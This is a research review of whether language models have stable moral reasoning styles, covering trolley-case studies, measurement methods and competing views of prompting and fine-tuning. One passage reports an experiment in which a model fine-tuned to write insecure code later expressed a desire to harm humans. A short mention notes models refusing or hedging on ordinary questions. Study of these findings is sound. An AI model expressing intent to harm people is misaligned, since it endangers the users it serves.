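# How stable language models' moral reasoning is under prompting and fine-tuning

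## What a moral reasoning style is and how it is measured

People now ask large language models for moral advice, and researchers test the models on the same moral cases that psychologists give to human volunteers. A moral reasoning style is a recurring pattern in the moral choices a model makes and the reasons it gives for them. One model consistently chooses to save the larger number of people, another declines to endorse any act that harms someone, and a third gives opposite answers to the same choice depending on how the question is worded. Researchers disagree about whether a style is a property of the model or a result of how the questions are asked, and much of that disagreement stems from how styles are measured.

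### The trolley and the footbridge

Many of the test cases derive from one thought experiment. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Utilitarianism is the theory that people should always produce the most well-being overall, so the utilitarian answer to a case is the one with the best total outcome, which here means pulling the lever. Deontology is a family of theories on which duties and prohibitions can outrank good results, so the deontological answer keeps to a duty or prohibition even when the total outcome is worse. In this case, that means following the ban on killing and not pulling the lever.

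In the footbridge case, the trolley again threatens five people, but the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. In both cases one person dies to save five, yet people answer differently. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) collected answers from 70,000 volunteers. Averaged over countries, 81% endorsed pulling the lever and 51% endorsed the push, and pulling the lever had more support in every country.

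The usual explanation points to two differences. The person on the side track dies as a side effect, since the plan would work just as well if the track were empty, whereas the man on the bridge is the means of stopping the trolley. Pushing him also takes personal force, which pulling a lever does not. A third case helps to separate these factors. In it, the side track loops back towards the five, and only the body of the one person on it stops the trolley. Nobody is pushed, but the death is arguably a means, and endorsement was 72%, between the rates for the other two cases. The volunteers came through a popular website and were disproportionately young, male and college-educated, so the percentages are a poor guide to world opinion, though the ordering of the cases is more reliable.

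The pair is useful for testing language models because a model that only counted lives would treat both cases alike. Only some models come close to doing so.

### Verdict and rationale

The verdict is the choice or judgment a model gives on a case. A rationale is a reason the model states for that verdict, before or after giving it. Either can change without the other changing.

Suppose the brakes of a self-driving car fail and it must hit either one pedestrian or five. A model's answer is to save the five. Its rationale is that everyone on the road has an equal claim to rescue, that there is a duty to meet such claims, and that passing over five people would treat them as if they did not matter. The answer is utilitarian, but the rationale is based only on duties and equal standing, not on the best total outcome.

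In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) put 640 car cases of this type to 85 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They sorted the models' stated reasons into 16 types, half about outcomes and half about duties or rights. They classed "egalitarianism", the reason that all individuals count as morally equal, with duties and rights, yet models that cited it more often also saved the larger group more often. The balance between outcome reasons and duty reasons was not strongly correlated with how often a model saved the larger group.

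Results also depend on whether the model gives its reasons before or after its decision. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, models scored 0.79 when the prompt asked for reasons first and 0.64 when it asked for the decision first. The share of outcome reasons exceeded the share of duty reasons by 0.05 in reasoning written before the decision and by 0.23 in explanations written after it. Some of the later explanations may justify a choice the model reached in some other way, but the experiment cannot show whether they do.

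Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, report a mismatch between justifications and choices in some of the 13 models they tested. They graded answers on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B showed the largest gaps between high-stage justifications and lower-stage choices. Kohlberg's stages grade reasoning, so assigning a stage to a choice requires an extra assumption, which weakens this evidence. Still, a study that records only a model's justifications or only its choices should not be used to infer the other.

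### Ways of measuring, and what they miss

The simplest method is forced choice, in which researchers give the model a case and two options, require it to pick one, and count its choices. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) did this with 1,367 scenarios and 28 models in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. The method takes little effort and the verdicts are easy to compare, but it leaves out the model's reasons, and forcing a choice can affect the result. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) showed this with a political questionnaire. Models gave different answers when the prompt did not force them to pick an option, and their answers also depended on how the prompt forced the choice.

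Refusals make moral reasoning harder to measure. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) found that GPT-4o often refused or hedged when the trolley question asked for advice ("Should I pull the lever?") but answered readily under other wordings. He argues that such refusals are safety behavior and not evidence of a moral stance. If a study reports only the share of "yes" answers, a model that often refuses will look deontological. Samway and colleagues repeated each question up to ten times until they got a usable answer. Most models needed fewer than two attempts on average, and many apparent refusals were formatting faults, but this procedure also discards real refusals.

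Free-text answers avoid this forcing by letting the model write what it likes. A second model, the judge, then sorts each answer into categories. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) describes judge models with scoring rubrics as standard for open-ended answers. Samway and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and compared its labels with those of two graduate students. It had a decent F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect and both missed and false labels lower the score. But one student labeled 64 responses and the other only eight, so the judge's error rate is only roughly known. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), the same judge agreed with human annotators 87% of the time on whether a model had re-checked its conclusion.

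An older technique counts words from a moral dictionary, which favors models that write longer answers, since these contain more moral words of every kind. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) checked for this by re-scoring the same rationales with a classifier less sensitive to length, and the patterns held. Changing the scoring tool doesn't make the categories less ambiguous, though. Samway and colleagues' scheme counts "Save the vulnerable" as a duty, but someone could also defend it by its results.

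Questionnaires from moral psychology ask about principles directly. For example, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how far a person endorses values such as care, fairness and authority. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave it and two tests of prejudice to 17 models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rephrasing the items had little effect. Reversing the order of the answer options changed many of the models' answers, though it hardly affects people's. A more serious problem was that scores on the moral questionnaire correlated weakly or negatively with the advice the same models gave on realistic dilemmas.

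Using tests made for humans does not seem to fully explain the gap between models' self-reports and their behavior. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, built a questionnaire from traits specific to language models, such as refusing too much, and compared the scores with human ratings of the models' behavior. The average correlation was only 0.09. The questionnaire measured general habits rather than moral choices, but the result is still a reason for caution about taking a model's account of its own principles at face value. Even when self-report and behavior match, the match can mislead, so *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) separates cases where a stable state of the model shapes both from cases where they agree only because the self-report is still in the conversation when the model acts.

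### Kahane's objection

All of this assumes that a "yes" to the trolley case has something to do with utilitarianism, which the philosopher Guy Kahane denies. *Sidetracked by trolleys* (Kahane, 2015) is about people, but its argument also applies to language models.

Kahane points out that utilitarianism is distinctive in demanding the greatest possible total of well-being and in counting everyone's well-being equally, strangers and family alike. Endorsing the sacrifice of one person to save five requires neither commitment. Ordinary morality already holds that saving more lives is better than saving fewer, that there is a duty to rescue people in an emergency, and that a serious enough emergency can outweigh a rule against harm. Someone can therefore endorse pulling the lever in a trolley case by weighing one duty against another. A utilitarian would also have to sacrifice fifty people to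 save fifty-one, and would have to call the sacrifice required, whereas most people call it merely permissible. He adds that philosophers first devised trolley cases to work out a puzzle within deontology, not to test for utilitarians.

*‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2015) found that people's willingness to endorse sacrifice did not go with impartial concern for others. In one of its studies, 194 Americans responded to four footbridge-style dilemmas. Those who endorsed more sacrifices scored somewhat higher on a psychopathy scale (a correlation of 0.29) and were more lenient about business wrongdoing such as padded expense accounts (0.25). These personality findings probably tell us little about language models, but calling a model's answer "utilitarian" likewise only labels its verdict and doesn't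 explain why the model gave it.

*Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, a later paper from Kahane's group, treats willingness to harm for a greater good and impartial concern for everyone as separate dimensions. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale scores each from 1 to 7. One item on impartial concern states that it is wrong to keep money one does not need if it could do others a great deal of good. One on harm states that innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage if more are saved overall. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) gave the scale to 15 models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 period and averaged the results over six versions of the instructions, some with the answer scale reversed. Gemini Pro 1.0 scored 5.82 on impartial concern and 1.65 on harm, against 3.65 and 3.31 in a human sample. A single score would not show that the model was more utilitarian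 than people on the first dimension and less on the second. The scale still has the weaknesses of a questionnaire.

### Training stages and the system prompt

A model's moral reasoning style could come from its training or from its system prompt. Developers first train a base model on a huge amount of text. It can continue text but does not yet behave as an assistant. All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and learns to favor the kinds that score well. All these stages change the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. It leaves the weights unchanged and stops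 affecting the model when it is removed.

### Four tests of stability

Researchers can put a style under pressure in four ways, and a style may pass one test and fail another.

Researchers can repeat the same prompt to estimate how often a model gives a particular verdict. A single answer is weak evidence of this because models usually choose their words with some randomness.

Researchers can reword the prompt while keeping the case the same. Scherrer and colleagues asked each question in six forms, made from three templates and two orders of the options. Averaging the answers across forms can hide the effect of wording. A model that splits evenly between two actions on every form averages 50%, but so does a model that always picks the first action on three forms and always picks the second on the other three. The first model is undecided, while the second is certain each time but changes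 its answer with the wording. To tell them apart, the method computes two numbers. One is the average entropy of the answers within a form, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each action. The other is a consistency score, equal to 1 minus the average divergence of each form's answers from the overall average. With base-2 logarithms, the undecided model scores 1 on both, and the wording-driven model scores 0 on both. Some experiments also pair wordings so that "yes" to one means the same as "no" to the other.

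A model's default moral reasoning style is the one it shows when the prompt names no theory, character or preferred answer. Researchers can instruct the model to reason differently, for example by naming a moral theory in the system prompt. If its style changes, the model can evidently produce another one, but it may well return to its default once the instruction is removed.

Finally, researchers can retrain the model on examples of another style and test it on held-out cases, which were not in the training data. This is the most direct check for a trained disposition, a tendency fixed in the weights that shows across many prompts and is hard to remove.

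### How many runs are enough

Suppose a model gives the utilitarian answer in 50 of 100 runs. The standard error of that rate is √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 10 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 40% and 60%. The margin is larger for the difference between two prompts because each rate has its own error. With 100 runs per prompt, it is about 14 points, so a move from 50% to 58% after a rewording may be due to chance. Halving a margin requires four times as many runs.

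The rate at which a model gives a particular answer can also change between days by more than chance would easily explain. On March 5, 2026, Himmelreich sent GPT-4o the same trolley prompt 1,000 times, and it answered "yes" in 30% of the runs. Nine days later, the same model version answered "yes" in 14% of 100 runs. The margin of error on that difference is about 7 percentage points, so the 16-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other serving software, outside the model's weights. A careful repetition test therefore has to spread its runs over several days, and even then it covers only one wording.

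## Three views of what the patterns are

GPT-4o's answers to one trolley question changed even with the date, which raises the question of whether the model had any style of moral reasoning to measure. Researchers hold three views. On the construction view, a model has no lasting style and builds each answer from the prompt. On the thin-default view, a model has a default style, but a sentence of instruction or a modest amount of training replaces it. On the disposition view, training fixes the style in the weights, and instructions mask it without removing it. Few researchers apply one view to everything. Most have made claims about one kind of model or behavior, which explains some of the disagreement.

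### The construction view

Himmelreich states this position without endorsing it. On what he calls an eliminativist reading, the model constructs its answer to a trolley question in context rather than revealing a hidden tendency, and different prompts activate different modes of reasoning. He treats the existence of a stable disposition as a hypothesis that gains support when several wordings produce the same answer. Any differences between the answers need explaining, and a better prompt would not settle the matter, because no single wording gives privileged access to a model's real leaning. He writes that his own data cannot decide between the two readings.

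*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* makes a stronger claim, that models' judgments of everyday disputes are "co-produced", meaning that the narrator's way of telling the story and the format of the task both help determine the verdict. When a prompt demanded a verdict from a fixed list of labels, the models acted something like moral judges. Given only the story, the same models mostly offered supportive, practical advice and blamed the narrator far less often. The vocabulary and confidence of their explanations also changed with the format, so the paper treats the explanations as rationalizations of whatever verdict the model reached. But trivial edits to a story changed verdicts about as rarely as asking again did. If models build their answers from the prompt, they consistently use some features of it and ignore others.

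In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) explain why the prompt might matter so much. A language model computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens so far. The system draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats. To make a chatbot out of a base model, developers begin the text with a hidden passage that describes a helpful assistant and gives sample dialogue. The model continues the text with what someone fitting that description might say. As the conversation grows, the user's words add to or override the description, and the character the model plays changes too.

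Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot to a player in a game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot picks nothing and only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, so fewer and fewer objects still fit. To check this, the other player can ask for the object at the end of the game and then have the system regenerate its reply. Sometimes it names a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, which could not happen if it had settled on one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues think the model likewise maintains a range of characters, which each turn of the conversation narrows. They conclude that the base model has no authentic voice of its own and that it is "role-play all the way down". They do not discuss moral theories, but by extension, a prompt that reads like a philosophy exam and one that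 reads like a plea for help would call up different characters, with different views on whether it is right to push someone off a bridge.

Their account is about base models, though. They say it is unclear how well it holds after fine-tuning, when the distinction between the model and its characters may start to break down. Nearly all studies of moral reasoning style test post-trained models.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to those models and bring it close to the disposition view. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and that the Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished model behaves. Part of their evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests,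 and the model later expressed a desire to harm humans. They think the training made the Assistant more like a character who would write such code. They are unsure how much of a model's behavior this account explains. If it explains moral judgment, a role-played character can have a lasting moral style, and calling a model's answers role-play is no longer an argument against dispositions.

### The thin-default view

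Himmelreich uses the word "default" for his models' readiness to pull the lever under many wordings. The idea that such defaults are shallow has a history outside ethics. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training, which they call alignment, teaches it which format to use with users. They fine-tuned a LLaMa model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. Human raters found its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

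The hypothesis covers knowledge and format, but not values. The most relevant evidence on values comes from 13 training examples in which the response partly or fully refused a harmful request and explained why. The trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, and did worse when the bad intent was only implicit. The test was small, but the result is consistent with the model already having some grasp of what a decent refusal looks like. If the model has also already learned different styles of moral reasoning, a handful of examples should be enough to switch between them.

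Later work has narrowed the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples. Improvements in format leveled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning in mathematics and multi-step questions kept improving with more. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Llama-3 8B solved 14.7% of grade-school math problems after training on the LIMA examples and 46.5% after training on 1,000 math examples. Yet GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers to the math problems 84% of the time. This is a concern for research on moral reasoning, because answers can sound well reasoned when they are not, and moral dilemmas have no answer key to check them against.

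*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the shallow part of what post-training adds. This part consisted mostly of stylistic tokens that organize a response, such as an opening "To find" or a concluding "Therefore".

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, gave the hypothesis a definition. Take a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ. The complexity of the task given the model is

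C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ },

the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The hypothesis then says that many tasks that would need a very long program from scratch need only a short one once a pretrained model is available. Its supporters had pointed variously to the few training examples required, the few parameters changed, or the success of prompts alone. On this definition, all of these are ways to find a short program. For some of the tasks they tried, which were mathematics, translation and instruction following, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance from open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

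None of those tasks was moral, but the definition helps to clarify what it means for a default to be easy to change. An instruction to judge as a utilitarian takes up fewer than a hundred bytes. If it reliably produces utilitarian answers, that style has very low complexity given the model. However, the measure does not capture what happens to the old style, and a program that consists of a prompt leaves every weight unchanged. Low complexity therefore shows that a default is easy to override, but the thin-default view also requires it to be easy to replace.

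An and Du (2026) try to do that in *MoralReason*. They distinguish the moral preferences a model picks up from a conversation, for instance by mimicking the user's moral identity, from those encoded in its parameters. Clearing the conversation removes the first kind, so they aim their training at the second. They used 119 cases to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, toward a chosen theory, and its choices on unseen cases moved toward utilitarianism in one run and deontology in another. They agree with the disposition view that the parameters hold moral preferences, but disagree about how much work it takes to change them.

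### The disposition view

People who hold this view stress that post-training always starts from a model already shaped by pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score candidate answers so that reinforcement learning can favor the better ones. Developers build reward models to represent human preferences, but usually start from an existing language model. Reward models built on Llama favored words such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma favored words such as "love" and "friends". Training both on identical preference data narrowed the gap, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs of answers or more. The researchers write that reward models "are not a blank slate". They argue that because there is many orders of magnitude more pretraining data than preference data,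 pretraining probably does more to shape a model's moral "intuitions" than developers have recognized. The evidence consists of scores for single words, so it bears only indirectly on how a model would judge a moral dilemma.

The hundred thousand pairs and LIMA's 1,000 examples measure different things. Zhou and colleagues asked how much training a model needs to produce good answers, while Christian and colleagues asked how much it takes before two models with different origins have the same preferences. A model could learn a new manner from 1,000 examples and still have different preferences from other models after many times more.

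*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) distinguishes latent bias, an internal pattern that a model acquires in pretraining, from observed bias, which appears in its outputs. Fine-tuning can change the observed bias while the latent bias continues to shape the outputs. To find where biases originate, Itzhak and colleagues took two pretrained models with different biases and trained each on the other's instruction data. If the biases stay with the pretrained model instead of following the data, their source is pretraining rather than fine-tuning. Across 32 cognitive biases in two older open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, they mostly stayed with the pretrained model.

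Others think the patterns are set later in training. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured the stances of small Llama and Qwen models on topics such as immigration, and concluded that supervised fine-tuning generally sets these stances and later preference optimization rarely changes them. But they also found that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values. When they made pairs that differed in values, preference optimization did change the models' stances. A pattern can therefore survive further training just because that training didn't favor different values.

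### Where the predictions differ

Most of these predictions are inferences from the arguments, since few of the researchers have published theirs in this form.

| View | Rewording the same case | Instruction to use another theory | Fine-tuning toward another theory, tested on new cases | Later training on unrelated material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Verdicts change when the wording implies a different speaker or task | Verdicts and reasons both follow the instruction | Answers change on prompts that resemble the training prompts, and much less elsewhere | No style persists; answers depend on how the model now reads each prompt |
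| Thin default | Similar verdicts across neutral wordings | Complete switch, even from a short instruction | A few hundred examples replace the default, on new cases too | The new style gives way about as easily as it came |
| Disposition | The same tendency across many wordings and formats | Partial switch, with traces of the old style | Slow or incomplete change, weakest on cases unlike the training cases | The original style survives, and tends to return if earlier retraining had suppressed it |

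Removing an instruction is a poor test, since all three views predict that the earlier answers will return. Rewording the prompt better separates the construction view from the other two. Retraining a model and then training it on something unrelated should best distinguish a thin default from a disposition, because it shows whether the retraining removed the old style or only suppressed it.

### Following instructions is also a disposition

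If a model sacrifices one person to save five by default, but declines when the system prompt tells it to reason as a strict deontologist, one trained tendency, compliance with instructions, may be outweighing another. The switch doesn't necessarily show that the model lacks a deep disposition. A base model has little tendency to follow instructions, and Bhatia and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning as the stage that teaches a model to do so. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that post-training shortened the programs needed for top performance from megabytes or gigabytes to a small fraction of that. A one-line instruction works as well as it does because developers have trained the model to respond to one.

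Marks and colleagues cite a training result that supports the same conclusion. Training on the insecure-code examples does not produce a broadly malicious model if the user's prompt in each example explicitly asks for insecure code. They reason that writing insecure code on request is no evidence of bad character. By the same logic, giving deontological answers on request is weak evidence about the model's own style.

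If supporters of the disposition view attribute every change under instruction to obedience, no experiment with instructions could count against the view. They need to say what signs of the old disposition would remain if the model were only obeying. The old verdicts might reappear in hard cases or late in a long conversation, or the model might give the new theory's reasons for the old theory's choices. If a model switched completely on every case, and fine-tuning on a few hundred examples made the switch permanent, that would be strong evidence against the view.

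### Different views for different parts

Each view could also be right about a different part of moral reasoning. The thin-default view looks most plausible for vocabulary, since a few examples can change a model's manner. An and Du evidently saw the risk that a model would learn only the words. Their training rewards the choice and the theory's keywords separately, with points set so that keywords can't make up for a wrong choice.

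Verdicts are harder to match to one of the three views, and one model's verdicts can support different views on different cases. GPT-4o almost never endorsed pushing the man off the footbridge under any of Himmelreich's wordings, but its answers to the trolley case varied widely.

Framing effects are changes of answer between logically equivalent descriptions, such as a treatment with a 90% survival rate and one with a 10% mortality rate. Naming a moral theory in the prompt gives a model a reason to change its verdicts but no guidance on treating equivalent descriptions alike, so a framing effect could easily persist when the theory changes. Answers that change with the wording seem to support the construction view, but if they change in the same direction on case after case, the sensitivity to wording may itself be a stable disposition. To distinguish these two possibilities, an experiment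 has to record which way the answers move as well as how often.

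## Patterns models show without instruction

All three views make claims about a model's default style. Models show regular patterns without instruction, but many of these patterns depend on the kind of case, so labeling a whole model utilitarian or deontological, as researchers often do, is hard to defend.

### Reasons and choices in the car cases

Samway and colleagues varied the people in danger across their 640 car cases by age, gender, fitness and social status (a doctor, an executive, a criminal, a homeless person). They also varied the size of each group from one to five people. For each model, they computed one number for its reasons and another for its choices.

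The first number is the share of outcome (consequentialist) reasons minus the share of duty (deontological) reasons:

reason gap = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C and D are the total weights of the two kinds. A gap of +1 means that every reason concerns outcomes, and −1 means that every reason concerns duties or rights. The judge model lists the reasons in an answer from most to least relevant, and the reason in position i has weight 1/i. Suppose it lists "save the most lives", then "all individuals are morally equal", then "save the vulnerable". The weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so C is 1, D is 5/6 and the gap is about +0.09. If all reasons counted equally, the same answer would score −0.33. For mixed answers like this one, the weighting decides which label fits.

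The second number, which they call utility, covers only cases with unequal groups:

utility = Σ (people saved − smaller group) / Σ (larger group − smaller group).

Suppose a model saves two people over one, then saves one doctor over five criminals. It saves the one extra life available in the first case and none of the four in the second, so its utility is 1/5, or 0.2, even though it chose the larger group half the time. A model that always picked the first option would average 0.5 if the larger group came first half the time. Samway and colleagues found that models with higher utility were much more likely to keep their choice when the options swapped places, so a middling score is weak evidence that a model is respecting a duty.

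Every model's reasons leaned more toward duty when the groups were equal in size than when they were not. This makes sense because a choice between one girl and one elderly woman offers no larger group to save, and models often resort to equal treatment. The difference was larger in models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But averaged over both kinds of case, the reason gap had no significant relation to capability (a correlation of −0.23), because the trends for equal and unequal groups went in opposite directions.

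The models' reasons also varied by topic. When models reasoned before choosing, the average gap was +0.36 in cases about age and −0.14 in cases about gender, while utility was 0.78 for age and 0.82 for gender. Samway and colleagues suggest that people tend to discuss age in terms of life expectancy and gender in terms of discrimination. If so, the models have learned which arguments usually accompany each topic, and those arguments make little difference to the choice.

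The same disconnect helps explain why models that reasoned before choosing leaned further toward duty reasons than models that explained themselves afterwards, yet saved more lives. These results are compatible because the appeal to equality, a duty reason, doesn't count against saving the larger group. Samway and colleagues guess that a model forced to choose at once relies on associations with the people described, such as doctors and criminals, and then constructs an outcome-based justification. The two prompts also differed by a word. The decide-first prompt asked for "reasoning" instead of a "scratchpad" because models kept writing their scratchpad first even when told to decide first.

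Six models that write out long reasoning before they answer show a related shift. Samway and colleagues paired each with its closest standard counterpart:

| Standard model → reasoning model | Reason gap | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B → QwQ 32B | −0.09 → 0.18 | 0.77 → 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 30B A3B, reasoning off → on | −0.04 → 0.13 | 0.92 → 0.94 |
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning off → on | −0.23 → −0.01 | 0.95 → 1.00 |
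| Llama 3.1 8B → R1 Llama 8B | −0.08 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B → R1 Llama 70B | −0.12 → −0.09 | 0.74 → 0.99 |
| DeepSeek V3 → DeepSeek R1 | 0.09 → 0.05 | 0.94 → 0.96 |

All six reasoning models had higher utility than their standard counterparts, and all but DeepSeek R1 cited relatively more outcome reasons. With so few pairs, the differences are only just statistically significant, and the prompts were not identical, since the standard models had to be told to reason. Himmelreich separately tested whether reasoning makes OpenAI's models more utilitarian on the trolley case itself. With reasoning off, Qwen 3 32B gave mostly deontological reasons, based on duty, but still saved nearly every life it could, which is close to what a perfect utilitarian would do.

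Preference optimization caused the same divergence between reasons and choices in three of the four open models that Samway and colleagues compared before and after that stage of training. Utility rose in all four models, but in those three the reason gap shifted toward duty, falling from 0.26 to 0.15 in OLMo 2 32B, from 0.04 to −0.10 in OLMo 2 13B, and from −0.07 to −0.12 in Tülu 3 70B. In the much smaller Instella 3B, the gap rose from 0.26 to 0.33.

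### Harm as a means and impartial concern

The car cases cannot show whether a model would accept harm as a means to a good end, because no death in them is what saves the other group. The Greatest Good Benchmark of Marraffini and colleagues asks about this directly. A thoroughgoing utilitarian should score high on both of its dimensions. These are some of the averages on the seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral:

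| | Impartial concern | Harm as a means |
|---|---|---|
| Human sample | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.58 | 3.22 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Yi 6B | 5.37 | 3.72 |

Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models strongly endorse impartial concern and strongly reject harm as a means, a combination that matched neither the human sample nor philosophers of any one moral school. The evidence is stronger for the rejection of harm. They discarded five of the 30 scores because the model's answers varied too much to average. Of the 11 usable scores on harm, ten were below the human average. The high scores on impartial concern came mostly from small models. GPT-4 matched the human average on that dimension, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were below it. Yi 6B, one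 of the smallest models, was the only one above the human average on both dimensions, and even it leaned towards rejecting harm as a means.

Nine statements are a weak basis for a moral profile, so Marraffini and colleagues had GPT-4 write new ones and kept 90 after three experts reviewed them. When they retested nine open models, nearly all the averages were within a point of those for the original statements. That margin is wide on a seven-point scale, but much smaller than the gap between Gemma and GPT-4 on impartial concern.

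All these models date from 2023 and 2024. *CORDA* (2026) found the same reluctance to cause harm in newer models, with a near-universal default of avoiding direct harm rather than minimizing total harm.

### Which wrongs count most

Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt developed, offers another way to describe a moral style besides utilitarianism and deontology. It explains moral disagreement by the different importance people attach to care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing, most of which show a violation of one of these foundations. In a fairness case, a student copies a classmate's answers on an exam. In a loyalty case, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Twenty-one models from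 six companies rated how wrong each act was, from 0 to 4, and Kirgis subtracted the average rating given by a representative sample of Americans from the models' ratings.

On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as worse than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less bad. Liberals differ from conservatives in the same way in American surveys. The gap between models and people was largest for loyalty, especially in OpenAI's models. When Kirgis plotted the models by their ratings, those from the same company tended to cluster, and newer and more capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were further from the human average than earlier ones.

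Every model saw the same cases in the same words, so the clustering is some evidence that models have their own styles. Differences in the companies' post-training could explain it, but Kirgis could not test this. The study used a single human sample, one set of vignettes, and no models newer than the first half of 2025.

More recent models look much more alike on a different measure. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which of two people was morally better, given two acts by each. They turned the choices into ratings for 160 such people, and the average correlation between two models' ratings was 0.94. This may not contradict Kirgis, because the acts ranged from running into a burning building to save a stranger to poisoning a neighbor's dog, and models can agree on that ordering but differ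 on how bad it is to mock one's employer. People described by sanctity acts got the lowest average rating in all ten models, but the sanctity acts in the set could have been worse than the others, so this doesn't show how much weight the models give to sanctity.

A profile built from averages can also suggest a ranking of moral values that the model doesn't consistently follow. If a model ranks moral values, its choices should be transitive, so a model that judges betrayal worse than disobedience and disobedience worse than cheating should also judge betrayal worse than cheating. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok. Each model was given six sets of violations, from more to less severe, with every pair presented in both orders. Of the resulting 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking,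 but only eight fitted one decisively, with the model at least 90% likely to follow the ranking on every pair. Reversing the order of the pairs changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with the same result in both orders for three of its six sets.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all its sets, a clear ranking emerged for four of the five models. The four rankings were nearly identical, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set.

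A small invented example shows how this can happen. Let A, B and C be three violations.

| Chance of judging the first one worse | A over B | B over C | A over C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | None (a cycle) |
| Set 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | A, C, B |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.65 | A, B, C |

The model did not follow the average's order in either set. The models Kirgis tested rated one act at a time, so the order of options could not distort their answers. But a company's average on loyalty could still hide large differences between loyalty cases. Wasson and colleagues ran all five models with reasoning switched off and read their choices from the first token's probabilities, so models that reason before answering may do better.

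### Consistency within one theory

A model might still reason coherently within a moral theory once a case suggests one. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested this with three small models: GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They wrote four scenarios. In one, a dying woman with dementia asks every morning where her late husband is, and her child says he is at the grocery store. For each scenario they wrote three prompts that hint at deontology without naming it, three that hint at utilitarianism and three at virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express. Each model answered all 36 prompts, giving 108 answers. AI agents and human annotators translated the answers into logical statements about what is obligatory or permissible, and the researchers checked each pair of answers in a group of three for conflicts.

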